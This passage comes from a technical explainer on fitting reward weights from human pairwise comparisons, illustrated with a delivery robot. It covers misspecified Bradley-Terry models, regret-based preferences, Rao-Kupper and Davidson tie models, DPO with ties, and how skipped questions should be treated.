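The fit ranks Y above X, although X wins their direct comparison. Since X and Y each differ from Z by one unit of one objective, x and y are also the fitted weights on clearance and speed. The ratio of x to y is 0.8 instead of 2, and a planner using these weights would move the robot at A's pace. The table shows the exact fit for ε = 0.4.

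| Pair | True utility gap | Attention | Observed choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| X over Z | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| Y over Z | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Y's easy win over Z raises its utility by more than its narrow loss to X lowers it.

A program can detect this problem by adding up the log-odds around a cycle. Xing proves that a set of utilities can reproduce all the answers only if every such sum is zero. Here the log-odds of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. If attention were the same for every pair, the sum would be zero and the fit would only rescale the weights. The test misses some biases, such as that of the owner who judges by the end of a clip. He answers like an unbiased person with different weights, so every cycle still sums to zero.

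A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either. Utilities of 10, 1 and 0 fit the same answers as 2, 1 and 0 if viewers pay even less attention to X's advantages. If the defaults are also unknown, any utilities will fit.

Low attention increases the number of answers needed, even when the attention is known, because the information in an answer falls with the square of the attention. Xing's lower bound is 21 answers for finding out which of X and Z is better with at most a 5% chance of error. For Y and Z the bound is 2 answers, although the gap between them is half as large as the gap between X and Z.

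Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). So no single set of scores fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. The misfit may not come from attention, since the votes pool many people and prompts. When Xing counted ties as half wins, the evidence for cycles weakened to p = 0.06.

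A second dataset measures attention more directly. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true difference in quality between the bars. The steepness of people's choice curves varied sixfold. When people looked at one bar for a second longer, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same increase as for a full step in quality, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose. Judging angles is simpler than judging a robot's conduct, and these figures show only that such effects exist.

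### What the fitted weights mean when the model is wrong

As noted earlier, a fit to such answers settles on the closest Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues define how close a model is. If people choose the first run with probability p and the model predicts q, the mismatch for that pair is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

With unlimited data, the fit minimises the average of this quantity over all the questions. In the example with ε = 0.4, suppose the person compares X and Y three times as often as each of the other pairs. The weights change from (1.11, 0.98) to (0.95, 1.14), and X moves ahead of Y, even though the person's answer probabilities are the same. The ratio of clearance to speed is now 1.2, still far from 2.

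Pukdee and colleagues simulated comparisons of 16 items to test the effect of more data. One set of answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. They distorted the other set so that no scores could reproduce it, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. As the number of answers rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the distorted set. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so checking only whether they had settled would not reveal the problem.

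They also describe a case where the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, which is when the winners and losers of the recorded comparisons look like independent draws from two separate pools. An item's utility is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. An engineer who pairs each flawed run with a corrected version breaks this independence, because the loser then largely determines the winner. The formula can still hold for such pairs, but its use needs another justification.

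### Judging a clip by where it leads

Most programs also assume that viewers judge a clip by adding up the rewards within it, but viewers may care more about what happens next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In another, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher total, but the researchers suspect that most people prefer the second.

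Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable effects:

regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from its end)

The logistic function is then applied to the second clip's regret minus the first's.

Suppose each step the delivery robot takes has a reward of −1, and the customer is five steps away by the direct route and nine by a detour. One clip shows the first two steps of the direct route, and the other shows the first two steps of the detour. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. But the best total reward for the rest of the trip is −3 after the direct clip and −7 after the detour clip, so their regrets are 0 and 4. The regret formula therefore gives the direct clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

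A learned weight can have the wrong sign if the owner compares clips by regret but the program assumes the owner adds up rewards. Suppose the direct route leads through a crowd, so its clip scores 1 less for clearance, which lowers its reward by 2. The direct route still has 2 less regret than the other route, so the owner picks it 88% of the time. Both clips have the same number of steps and the preferred one has less clearance, so the program gives clearance a weight of −2, when the true weight is 2. Showing whole deliveries avoids this error, because regret and summed reward predict the same choices when both runs start in the same place and reach an end, and chance plays no part.

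Knox and colleagues tested which formula describes people better by having online workers compare clips from a grid-based delivery game, with a reward of 50 for arriving and a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. The researchers also prove that an unlimited number of answers based on regret determines a reward with the right optimal behaviour, even if people never make mistakes, while answers based on summed reward don't guarantee this. The regret formula assumes that viewers recognise the best move when they see it, which is easier on a small grid than on a crowded pavement.

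*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up paper, examines what the program learns when people answer by regret but it assumes summed reward. The paper describes the result as an advantage function, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Without the crowd, each step on the direct route would get 0 and each of the first two steps on the detour −2, although the true reward for each of these steps is −1. These values still favour the right route on this map. But they combine the owner's tastes with the layout of the streets, so they would mislead a planner after a road closure.

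### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Instead of changing the formula to suit people, researchers can try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this without altering what people want:

- **Showing the numbers.** People saw each clip's summed reward or regret while they compared. Their answers closely followed whichever formula the researchers were aiming for, but this requires knowing the reward already.
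- **Training.** People learned to apply one of the formulas, and this also worked well. In a follow-up where they had to apply it to a new task, the answers did not move towards one of the formulas at all, perhaps because the training was too tiring.
- **Rewording the question.** This helped, but the effect was significant only for some formulas in some settings.

A third formula measures how much a clip improves or worsens the owner's prospects. It differs from regret when luck affects the outcome. If the robot sensibly enters a gap and a child then runs into the gap, regret does not penalize the robot's choice, but the third formula penalizes the bad outcome. An engineer who wants to train owners must therefore decide which of these judgements the weights should reflect.

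### How accurate must the model of the person be?

No formula will describe the owner perfectly, so it matters how much harm a small error in the formula can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one, both about demonstrations rather than comparisons.

The worrying result is that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible.

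The proof places the person's bias where the data lie. Suppose the only demonstration is a robot driving at 1.37 metres per second. The person acts as the model predicts, except that if they cared about almost nothing but clearance, they would favour speeds in a tiny interval around 1.37 by a factor of a billion. The interval is so narrow that overall behaviour hardly changes, but this one demonstration is now overwhelming evidence that the person cares about almost nothing but clearance. A program that doesn't know about the exception draws a completely different conclusion. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

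A forced choice allows only two answers, so it has no such interval. But a small bias can still cause a larger error in the weights when the questions are too similar. In the earlier fit to two nearly redundant questions, raising the choices of A over B from 27 to 30 in 100 moved both weights by 0.3. If a bias caused those three extra choices, collecting more answers from the owner would not remove the error.

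The reassuring result needs the log-probability of every action to curve downwards, by at least an amount c, as the reward parameters move in any direction. Both the true and the assumed behaviour must meet this condition. Then:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between true and assumed behaviour

Halving the divergence halves the bound, so any improvement in the model of the person tightens it. A single comparison does not meet the condition because some changes to the weights leave the utility gap between its two trajectories unchanged. For comparisons, the closest equivalent to c would be the average curvature over a varied set of questions, which is small when the questions are similar.

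The bound can also be very loose. For people who undervalue the future, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in terms of the true and assumed discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the bound is 720.

Their experimental results are more encouraging than the formula. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played, the error in the inferred landing site shrank steadily.

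Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's bias can help a program infer their reward if the program models the bias. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and inferred each person's reward from demonstrations. In small random environments, every kind except loss aversion could reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality did, given enough data and the right degree of bias.

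In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four candidate rewards, so watching them revealed almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the uncertainty.

When the program modeled biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions from their demonstrations could be worse than its prior. Modeling the right kind of bias often made the conclusions much better, even when the bias's exact strength was unknown.

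The same can happen with comparisons. The earlier owner has weights of 1.5 for speed and −0.25 for energy, and every extra unit of speed uses 2 more units of energy, so ordinary answers reveal only the combined value of 1. Suppose this owner counts the first half of a clip a quarter as much as the second, and the extra speed always comes in the second half. If the robot uses the extra energy early, the perceived gap is 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.375. If it uses the energy late, the gap is 1.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. A program that accounts for the bias can solve these two equations for both weights, while one that doesn't would attribute the difference to chance.

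### When only the curve is wrong

Some errors change the size of the fitted weights but not their ratio. Suppose the answers depend on the two runs only through the utility gap, but the true curve is not logistic, perhaps because of lapses. In *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, Li and Duan (1989) proved that a fit with the wrong curve can still recover the direction of the weights if the score differences have an elliptical distribution. In such a distribution, points of equal density form ellipses around the average, as in a normal distribution.

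If the program shows the two runs in random order, the score differences in the Bradley-Terry fit average zero.

1. Take any candidate weights v, which predict a gap of v·Δ. The true gap is u = w·Δ.
2. Under an elliptical distribution, the average of v·Δ among all pairs with the same true gap is ku, for some constant k.
3. Among those pairs, the rest of v·Δ has nothing to do with the answers. The loss is convex, so replacing v·Δ with its average ku cannot make the expected loss worse.
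4. Since ku = (kw)·Δ, the weights kw do at least as well as v. The best fit is therefore a multiple of w, and the multiple is positive if larger gaps make the better run more likely to win.

In the earlier case where a program ignored a 10% lapse rate, unlimited answers to two fixed questions gave a weight ratio of 2.4. If the score differences had followed an elliptical distribution, ignoring the lapses would have shrunk both weights by the same factor and left the ratio at 2.

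Trajectory data often break the condition. Two questions repeated many times form a few isolated points, not an ellipse. Scores that count rare events, such as collisions, are zero for most pairs and large for a few. A program that shows only close pairs, or only pairs that trade speed against clearance, cuts away part of the distribution. The imagined trajectories for the lockdown, insulin and highway tasks differed in at most two features per question, which also rules out an ellipse when there are more than two features.

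The theorem does not cover inattention that varies from pair to pair, or an owner who forgets the start of a clip, because those answers depend on more than the utility gap. When the only error is in the curve, a program that invents its own score lists could draw the differences from a normal distribution, which is elliptical. With recorded runs, an engineer can only check how far the differences are from elliptical.

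## What does an "about equal" answer say about the weights?

Many comparison programs offer a third button beside "A" and "B" for runs that seem about equally good. This answer, called a tie, is also evidence about the weights, but it favors a different region of possible weights than a win does.

### A band instead of a side

On a graph of the two weights, A and B have equal utility along the line w·Δ = 0, where the clearance weight is 1.33 times the speed weight. A win for B makes the weights on one side of the line more likely, especially those far from it. A tie makes the weights in a band around the line more likely. If the owner reports a tie whenever the utility gap is smaller than 1, the band extends 1/2.5 = 0.4 to each side of the line, because the score difference Δ has a length of 2.5.

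People don't apply such a rule exactly, so the band has soft edges. The table shows the probabilities of the five candidate weight vectors from the Bayesian example after one answer about A and B. Each vector starts at 20%, and the update uses the Rao-Kupper model described below, with a threshold of 1.

| Candidate weights (speed, clearance) | Utility gap | After "A" | After a tie | After "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
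| (2, 1) | 2.5 | 58% | 15% | 1% |
| (1.58, 1.58) | 0.79 | 32% | 40% | 6% |
| (1, 2) | −1 | 9% | 37% | 19% |
| (0, 2.24) | −3.35 | 1% | 7% | 36% |
| (−1, 2) | −5 | under 1% | 2% | 38% |

The tie pulls the ratio of clearance to speed towards 1.33, so the candidates with ratios of 1 and 2 rank highest. It also nearly eliminates the owner who dislikes speed, who was the leading candidate after the answer "B".

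A tie is most useful when the two runs are very different. If they differ by only (0.2, −0.15), the owner will often report a tie whatever the weights are. That tie would favour (1, 2) over (2, 1) by a factor of 1.01, compared with 2.5 for a tie between A and B.

Ties alone cannot show which objectives the owner likes, so the program also needs some wins. The weights (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both make A and B equal, so a tie is equally probable under either. Ties on several different tradeoffs pull both weights towards zero. For example, B and C are equal only if the ratio of the weights is 3, and the line for that ratio crosses the line where A and B are equal only at (0, 0).

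### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Two models from around 1970 extend the Bradley-Terry formula to ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang et al., 2024) traces the older one, by Rao and Kupper (1967), to the argument that a judge who cannot perceive a small difference has no preference to express, so the model needs a threshold.

Suppose the owner perceives the utility gap u plus logistic noise, as in the noisy-perception account of Bradley-Terry. The owner chooses A if this noisy gap is above the tie threshold δ, chooses B if it is below −δ, and otherwise reports a tie. With β = 1:

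- P(A) = σ(u − δ)
- P(B) = σ(−u − δ)
- P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ = 0 there are no ties, and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The owner's gap for A and B is −1, so with δ = 1 the owner chooses A 12% of the time, chooses B 50% of the time, and reports a tie 38% of the time. The threshold δ is therefore the size of the gap at which the owner chooses the better run half the time.

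Both u and δ follow from the answers to a single repeated question. The log-odds of choosing A are u − δ = −2, and the log-odds of choosing B are −u − δ = 0. Half their difference gives u = −1, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives δ = 1. Testing the model requires a second question with a different gap, because two free numbers will always fit the two independent frequencies from one question.

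Like forced choices, ties cannot separate strong preferences from consistent answers. But the ratio of the threshold δ to a weight does not depend on β. Here this ratio is 0.5 for clearance, so if two runs are equally fast and differ by half a unit of clearance, the owner will name the better one about half the time.

During fitting, a tie pushes the weights by [P(B) − P(A)] × Δ. At the true weights, this push is 0.38 × (2, −1.5), or about (0.76, −0.57), which moves the weights towards speed and therefore towards the line where the two runs have equal utility. If the runs already have equal utility under the model, the push is zero. The log-likelihood remains concave in the weights and the threshold δ together, so estimating δ creates no spurious local maxima, unlike estimating a lapse rate.

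Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used the Rao-Kupper formula for comparisons of robot trajectories, with an "About Equal" button and a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person perceives. They built on a 1977 paper by Krishnan about thresholds of indifference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, later applied the same model to language models, believing they were the first to use it for human preferences. A recent use is *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which uses pairwise judgements to estimate how positive, intense and dominant the emotion in a video is, and includes a tie margin for pairs that look the same.

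### Davidson's third option

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from Luce's choice axiom. Chen and colleagues describe its two requirements:

1. The odds of A over B must equal the ratio of their strengths, as in Bradley-Terry, so P(A)/P(B) = e^u.
2. The probability of a tie must be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two, so P(tie) = ν√(P(A) × P(B)) for some constant ν.

The formula follows from these two requirements. The first holds if P(A) and P(B) are proportional to e^(u/2) and e^(−u/2). The geometric mean of these terms is 1, so P(tie) is proportional to ν by the second requirement.

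The three probabilities are therefore e^(u/2), e^(−u/2) and ν, each divided by their sum. A larger ν means more ties, and ν = 0 gives Bradley-Terry.

Under Luce's axiom, adding an option does not change the odds between the existing ones. In Davidson's model, adding a tie button reduces the answers for A and B by the same proportion, so the odds of B over A stay at 2.7 to 1. In the Rao-Kupper model, it reduces the answers for A, the worse run, by a larger proportion, so the odds rise to 50/12, or 4.2 to 1.

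No other choice of strengths would make the Rao-Kupper odds fit the Bradley-Terry model, because they break its product rule. Runs A, B and D have utilities of 5, 6 and 7, so under Rao-Kupper the odds of B over A and of D over B are both 4.19. The product rule would require odds of 17.6 for D over A, but Rao-Kupper gives 15.4. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's approach to ties among three or more items.

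The models also differ on easy questions, where one run is clearly better. With δ = 1 and ν = e − 1 (about 1.72), they give the same tie probability when the two runs are equally good, but Davidson's falls much more slowly as the gap in quality grows.

| Utility gap | Better run, Rao-Kupper | Tie, Rao-Kupper | Better run, Davidson | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 46% |
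| 1 | 50% | 38% | 41% | 43% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 57% | 36% |
| 4 | 95% | 4% | 80% | 19% |

In the first row, "better run" can mean either of the two runs. Asking an owner the same questions repeatedly can show which model fits their answers, because each model keeps a different ratio the same for every pair. The ratio is the share of ties divided by √(P(A) × P(B)) under Davidson, and the share of ties divided by P(A) × P(B) under Rao-Kupper.

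Davidson's model can also be read as two steps. The owner first decides whether to name a winner, based on the size of the gap, and if so picks one by the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a model with this structure for language models that compare texts such as cover letters. If the language model doesn't mention a feature, that counts as evidence that the two texts differ little on it.

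### Keeping, dropping or splitting the ties

The plain Bradley-Terry model allows only wins and losses, so analysts have to deal with ties before fitting it. There are several common ways to do this. Some analysts drop the ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier chatbot ranking that counted each tie as half a win for each side. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) mentions giving the win to one side at random. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) also lists counting a tie as a full win for each side.

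These habits give different estimates from the same answers. Suppose the owner follows the Rao-Kupper model with δ = 1, and B is better than A by 1. Then, out of 1,000 answers, about 500 are "B", 119 are "A" and 381 are ties.

| Treatment of the 381 ties | Calculation | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the Rao-Kupper model | half of [ln(500/500) − ln(119/881)] | 1.00 |
| Drop them, fit Bradley-Terry | ln(500/119) | 1.43 |
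| Half a win each, or a random winner | ln(690.5/309.5) | 0.80 |
| A full win for each | ln(881/500) | 0.57 |

Dropping the ties makes the owner look more decisive than they are, because only the answers with a large noisy gap remain. Splitting the ties, either by picking a winner at random or by giving each trajectory half a win, makes the owner look less decisive. Both ways of splitting lead to the same estimate with unlimited answers, but picking winners at random adds avoidable noise to a small sample.

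Each treatment moves the ratio of the weights slightly away from 2 because it doesn't stretch or shrink all gaps by the same factor. Dropping ties, for example, multiplies very small gaps by about 1.46 but adds only about 1 to very large ones. Suppose the program asks about A and B, and about two equally fast runs that differ by 2 units of clearance, which is a gap of 4. With unlimited answers, dropping the ties gives a ratio of 2.17 and splitting them gives 1.90. Both are much closer to 2 than the ratio of 8 that came from fixing both β and the sum of the weights.

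It is a worse mistake to drop the ties but keep the Rao-Kupper formula for the wins, σ(u − δ). The calculation then treats each recorded win as having cleared a threshold but leaves out the comparisons in which neither option did, so the estimated gap in the example is 2.2. Dividing each win's probability by the probability that the owner names any winner corrects this and brings the estimate back to 1.

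If the owner follows Davidson's model instead, dropping the ties loses information but causes no bias. For a gap of 1, the probability of "B" among the answers that name a winner is exactly σ(1), or 73%, whatever ν is. Splitting the ties would shrink that gap to 0.54 with ν = 1.72.

Splitting a tie into half a win for each side is less harmful when the goal is only a ranking. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when all pairs meet equally often, Davidson's model ranks items in the same order as a points system with two points for a win and one for a tie. Half wins give the same order. But a planner that trades speed against clearance also needs the sizes of the gaps between items.

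Choosing the wrong tie model can cause as much bias as ignoring ties. Davidson's formula fitted to the 1,000 answers above would match the odds of 500 to 119, and so give the same gap of 1.43 as ignoring ties. A tie model also doesn't always predict better. The 2022 paper on comparing algorithms tested Davidson's model against the simple treatments, and it did significantly worse on two measures of fit. The ties in that test came from a rule that counted small differences in performance as equal, not from human judges. Davidson's model also had to predict the ties themselves, which is harder and may explain part of the result.

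### When the owner has to choose

Without a tie button, a program can't record that a pair looks about equal to the owner, so the pair's effect on the weights depends on how the owner answers it.

Liu and colleagues assume that people with no preference pick a side at random. With θ = e^δ, the probability of recording "B" is then P(B) plus half of P(tie), and they derive what the Bradley-Terry fit will find with unlimited data:

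estimated gap = u + ln{[2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−u)] / [1 + θ² + 2θe^(−u)]}

For u = 1 and δ = 1, this gives 0.80, the same as splitting the ties. Unless the gap is zero, the estimate has the right sign but is too close to zero. The error never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.43 for δ = 1.

The theorem depends on the owner picking at random. The owner might instead follow a slight leaning, too weak to report as a preference, when the program requires an answer. In the Rao-Kupper model, this means choosing B whenever the noisy gap favours B at all. The probability of "B" is then σ(1), as in Bradley-Terry, and there is no bias. If the owner follows the leaning in half of these cases and guesses in the other half, the estimate is 0.90.

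It is hard to tell from ordinary data which of the two assumptions is right, since both produce plausible frequencies. A direct test would be to let the owner report a tie and then ask them which run they would pick if they had to. With a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, the better run would get 61% of these second answers if the owner follows their leaning and 50% if they guess. Liu and colleagues did not run such a test. They proved how large the bias is if people guess, but not whether people do guess.

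### How much a tie button adds

Fisher information measures how much an answer is expected to narrow down an estimate. The table lists the information each question gives about the utility gap, under the Rao-Kupper model with a known threshold of 1. Multiplying each value by ΔΔᵀ gives the information about the weights.

| Method | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie button, ties modelled | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.045 |
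| Forced choice, owner follows faint leaning | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Tie button, ties dropped, correct formula for the wins | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.007 |

At a gap of 1, the first figure comes from the three possible answers. Each contributes its probability times the square of its push on the gap:

- "B": 0.50 × 0.50² = 0.125
- "A": 0.119 × 0.881² = 0.092
- tie: 0.381 × 0.381² = 0.055

These add up to 0.27. The figure for a forced choice is p(1 − p) = 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20, so 72 answers with a tie button provide about as much information as 100 forced choices. If the program also has to estimate the threshold from this one question, the 0.27 falls to 0.22, still slightly better than a forced choice. If the owner guessed on tied pairs, the figure would be only 0.15, even if the program allowed for the guessing.

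Dropping ties loses no information when the two runs are equally good, because a tie then doesn't shift the estimated weights in either direction. It loses the most on easy questions, where the gap between the runs is large. At a gap of 4, the owner reports a tie only 4% of the time, but those ties provide most of the information because ties become less common as the gap grows.

More ties can reduce the information in an answer. With a threshold of 3, the owner would report a tie between A and B 86% of the time, and the information would drop to 0.12, below that of a forced choice.

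Under Davidson's model, the tie button loses its advantage. With ν = 1.72 and a gap of 1, an answer provides an average of 0.125 units of information if the program models the ties and 0.112 if it drops them, compared with 0.20 for a forced choice. The button reduces the probabilities of answering A and B by the same proportion, and the ties provide less information than the answers they replace. Whether to offer the button therefore depends partly on which model describes the owner.

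An engineer could test whether Rao-Kupper or Davidson fits better by asking the same question with the "about equal" button in some rounds and without it in others. Under Rao-Kupper, the odds of B over A would be 4.2 to 1 with the button and 2.7 to 1 without it, provided that the owner follows faint leanings. Under Davidson, they would be 2.7 to 1 in both cases. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 330 answers in each condition. In practice, the button's convenience may matter more, since people who can't see a difference may resent having to choose.

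### Ties in simulated robot tasks

Bıyık and colleagues tested the "About Equal" button on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, they simulated 100 users with random weights, whose answers followed the Rao-Kupper formula with δ = 1. They measured success by how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights.

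Programs learned faster with the "about equal" button than with forced choices, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. The button might help because it removes uncertain answers from the data, or because the ties are themselves informative.

To separate these, the researchers reran the simulations with the button in place. One version used the ties to update the weights. The other ignored them and removed those questions so they wouldn't come up again. Using the ties improved learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, but had very little effect in the linear system. This held for both methods of selecting questions.

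In another test, each user's threshold was drawn at random between 0 and 2, and the program's only information about it was that it wasn't negative. Learning was slower than with known thresholds but still faster than with forced choices, so an engineer doesn't need to know an owner's threshold in advance.

The simulated users followed the same formula that the program assumed, so these results show how useful ties are when the model is right. The paper's studies with real people didn't test ties, because the 15 participants in the driving and tossing simulations and the 12 who watched the physical robot had to choose one of the two options every time. They could say only afterwards whether they had been able to tell the options apart, and for some questions they had not.

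### Ties in training language models

Research on language models has tested tie models at a much larger scale, though with artificial ties. Both studies from 2024 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In DPO, the utility of a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. DPO puts the difference between the two responses' utilities into the Bradley-Terry formula.

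Developers often discard pairs of similar quality before training. Chen and colleagues kept them, and replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with Rao-Kupper's or Davidson's. They constructed the ties automatically:

- **Translation.** A model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair.
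- **Summaries.** The researchers first trained an ordinary DPO model on human comparisons. For each text, they then took the pair between which this model saw the smallest difference as a tie. These made up about 15% of the data.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if each had a real winner lowered performance. With either tie model, training on the ties as well worked about as well as training on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the reference model. The ties thus restrained training but did not improve the translations or summaries.

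The learned utilities changed more noticeably. On new Chinese-to-English pairs, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs often produced large utility gaps between translations of nearly equal quality. The standard deviation of these gaps was 13.2 in one setting, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version and 2.0 for the Davidson version. Accuracy in sorting pairs into wins and ties with the Rao-Kupper formula rose from 60% to 73%. It rose from 33% to 72% on the ties but fell from 87% to 75% on the clear pairs.

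Chen and colleagues set both models so that two equally good responses would tie half the time, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1.1. They did not estimate how often people report ties.

Liu and colleagues instead used a large public set of human comparisons that has no tie option. They corrected for the bias their theorem describes by solving for the true gap during training. A small language model ranked 53% of test pairs correctly without the correction and 60% with it, at θ = 5. They chose this θ because it did best on those same test pairs, so the gain may be slightly inflated. They also trained a larger model with the correction. Among comparisons with a clear winner, one AI judge preferred its responses to those of an uncorrected model 56% of the time, and another judge did so 54% of the time.

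The researchers also used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to judge whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled only 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. Because so few ties would hardly affect training, the researchers built smaller datasets with a higher share of them. The tie model's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with that share and was clearest when every pair was a tie.

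With θ = 5, two equally good responses should tie 67% of the time, yet the judges found ties in only about 0.5% and 2% of pairs. The correction may have helped for another reason, such as increasing the training pressure for large gaps between winners and losers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is the lack of ties from real people. The other study also lacks them, so neither shows that the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula describes when a person would press the "about equal" button.

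### Answers on a finer scale

A tie button adds one possible answer between "A" and "B", while a slider adds many. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people moved a slider to show how much they preferred one robot trajectory over another. In Bıyık's thesis, the slider gives a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no preference. Wilde and colleagues found that slider feedback improved learning in simulations, and two user studies suggested that it also helped with people.

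The noise model limits how much a finer scale can add. If the owner could report the noisy utility gap exactly, each answer would provide Fisher information of 1/3, whatever the true gap. At a gap of 1, an answer with a tie button already provides 0.27. At a gap of 4 it provides only 0.045, so a slider adds the most when the better run is obvious and the open question is how much better it is.

That limit assumes that the owner uses the slider the same way every time, but people's scores drift with their mood. A program that takes slider positions literally may treat that drift as a change in how much the owner cares. A tie button only requires the owner's idea of "about equal" to stay steady.

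## What does a skipped question say about the weights?

An owner who presses "about equal" has made a judgement. An owner who skips the question has not, and what we can learn from the skip depends on the reason for it. Suppose the program shows runs A and B and the owner moves on without answering. There are four plausible explanations:

- The owner was distracted, or the recording was too dark to see. Nothing follows about the weights.
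- The two runs seemed equally good. The utility gap is then close to zero, so the clearance weight is about 1.33 times the speed weight.
- Both runs were too poor to be worth ranking. Both utilities then lie below some level, but the gap between them could be anything.
- The owner could not decide how much clearance the extra speed was worth. No ratio follows, because the owner did not settle on one.

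The table shows how one skip changes the probabilities of the five candidate weight vectors from the earlier examples, each of which starts at 20%. The column for equal runs repeats the update for a tie. The column for poor runs uses a formula explained below, with the owner's level assumed to be 6.

| Candidate weights (speed, clearance) | Distracted | Seemed equal | Both too poor |
|---|---|---|---|
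| (2, 1) | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| (1.58, 1.58) | 20% | 40% | 7% |
| (1, 2) | 20% | 37% | 14% |
| (0, 2.24) | 20% | 7% | 28% |
| (−1, 2) | 20% | 2% | 48% |

If the runs seemed equal, the owner who dislikes speed is the least likely candidate. If both seemed too poor, that owner is the most likely, because they would think badly of both runs, especially A. There is no column for the fourth explanation because every candidate describes an owner with a fixed ratio.

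Treating every skip as a tie pulls the estimated ratio away from its true value of 2. Suppose the program asks about A and B 100 times and about E and F 100 times. Distractions make the owner skip 40 of the questions about A and B and none of the others. If the program drops the skips, the remaining answers still split 27/73 and the weights come out at (1, 2). If it counts each skip as half a win for each run, A's share rises to 36% and the weights become (1.86, 2.86), a ratio of 1.54. With 80 skips, the ratio falls to 1.38. A planner using that ratio would choose a run that scores (3, 1.1) over B, although the owner values that run at 5.2 and B at 6.

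Distraction can be a common reason for skipping a question. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities in pairs. Of these students, 91 overlooked the question about Paris and Milan. Of the other 212, 121 chose Paris, 59 chose Milan and 32 had no preference. Splitting those 32 evenly gives log-odds of 0.60 for Paris. An analyst who also treated the 91 overlooked questions as "no preference" would get 0.42, and so underestimate the strength of the students' preference by about a third.

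### When a skip can be ignored

To use the skips correctly, we have to include them in the likelihood. For a given pair of runs, let r(w) be the probability that an owner with weights w skips the question. The probability of an answer is then the product of two factors:

P(not skipped) × P(answer, given not skipped)

Taking logarithms, each question contributes one of two amounts to the log-likelihood:

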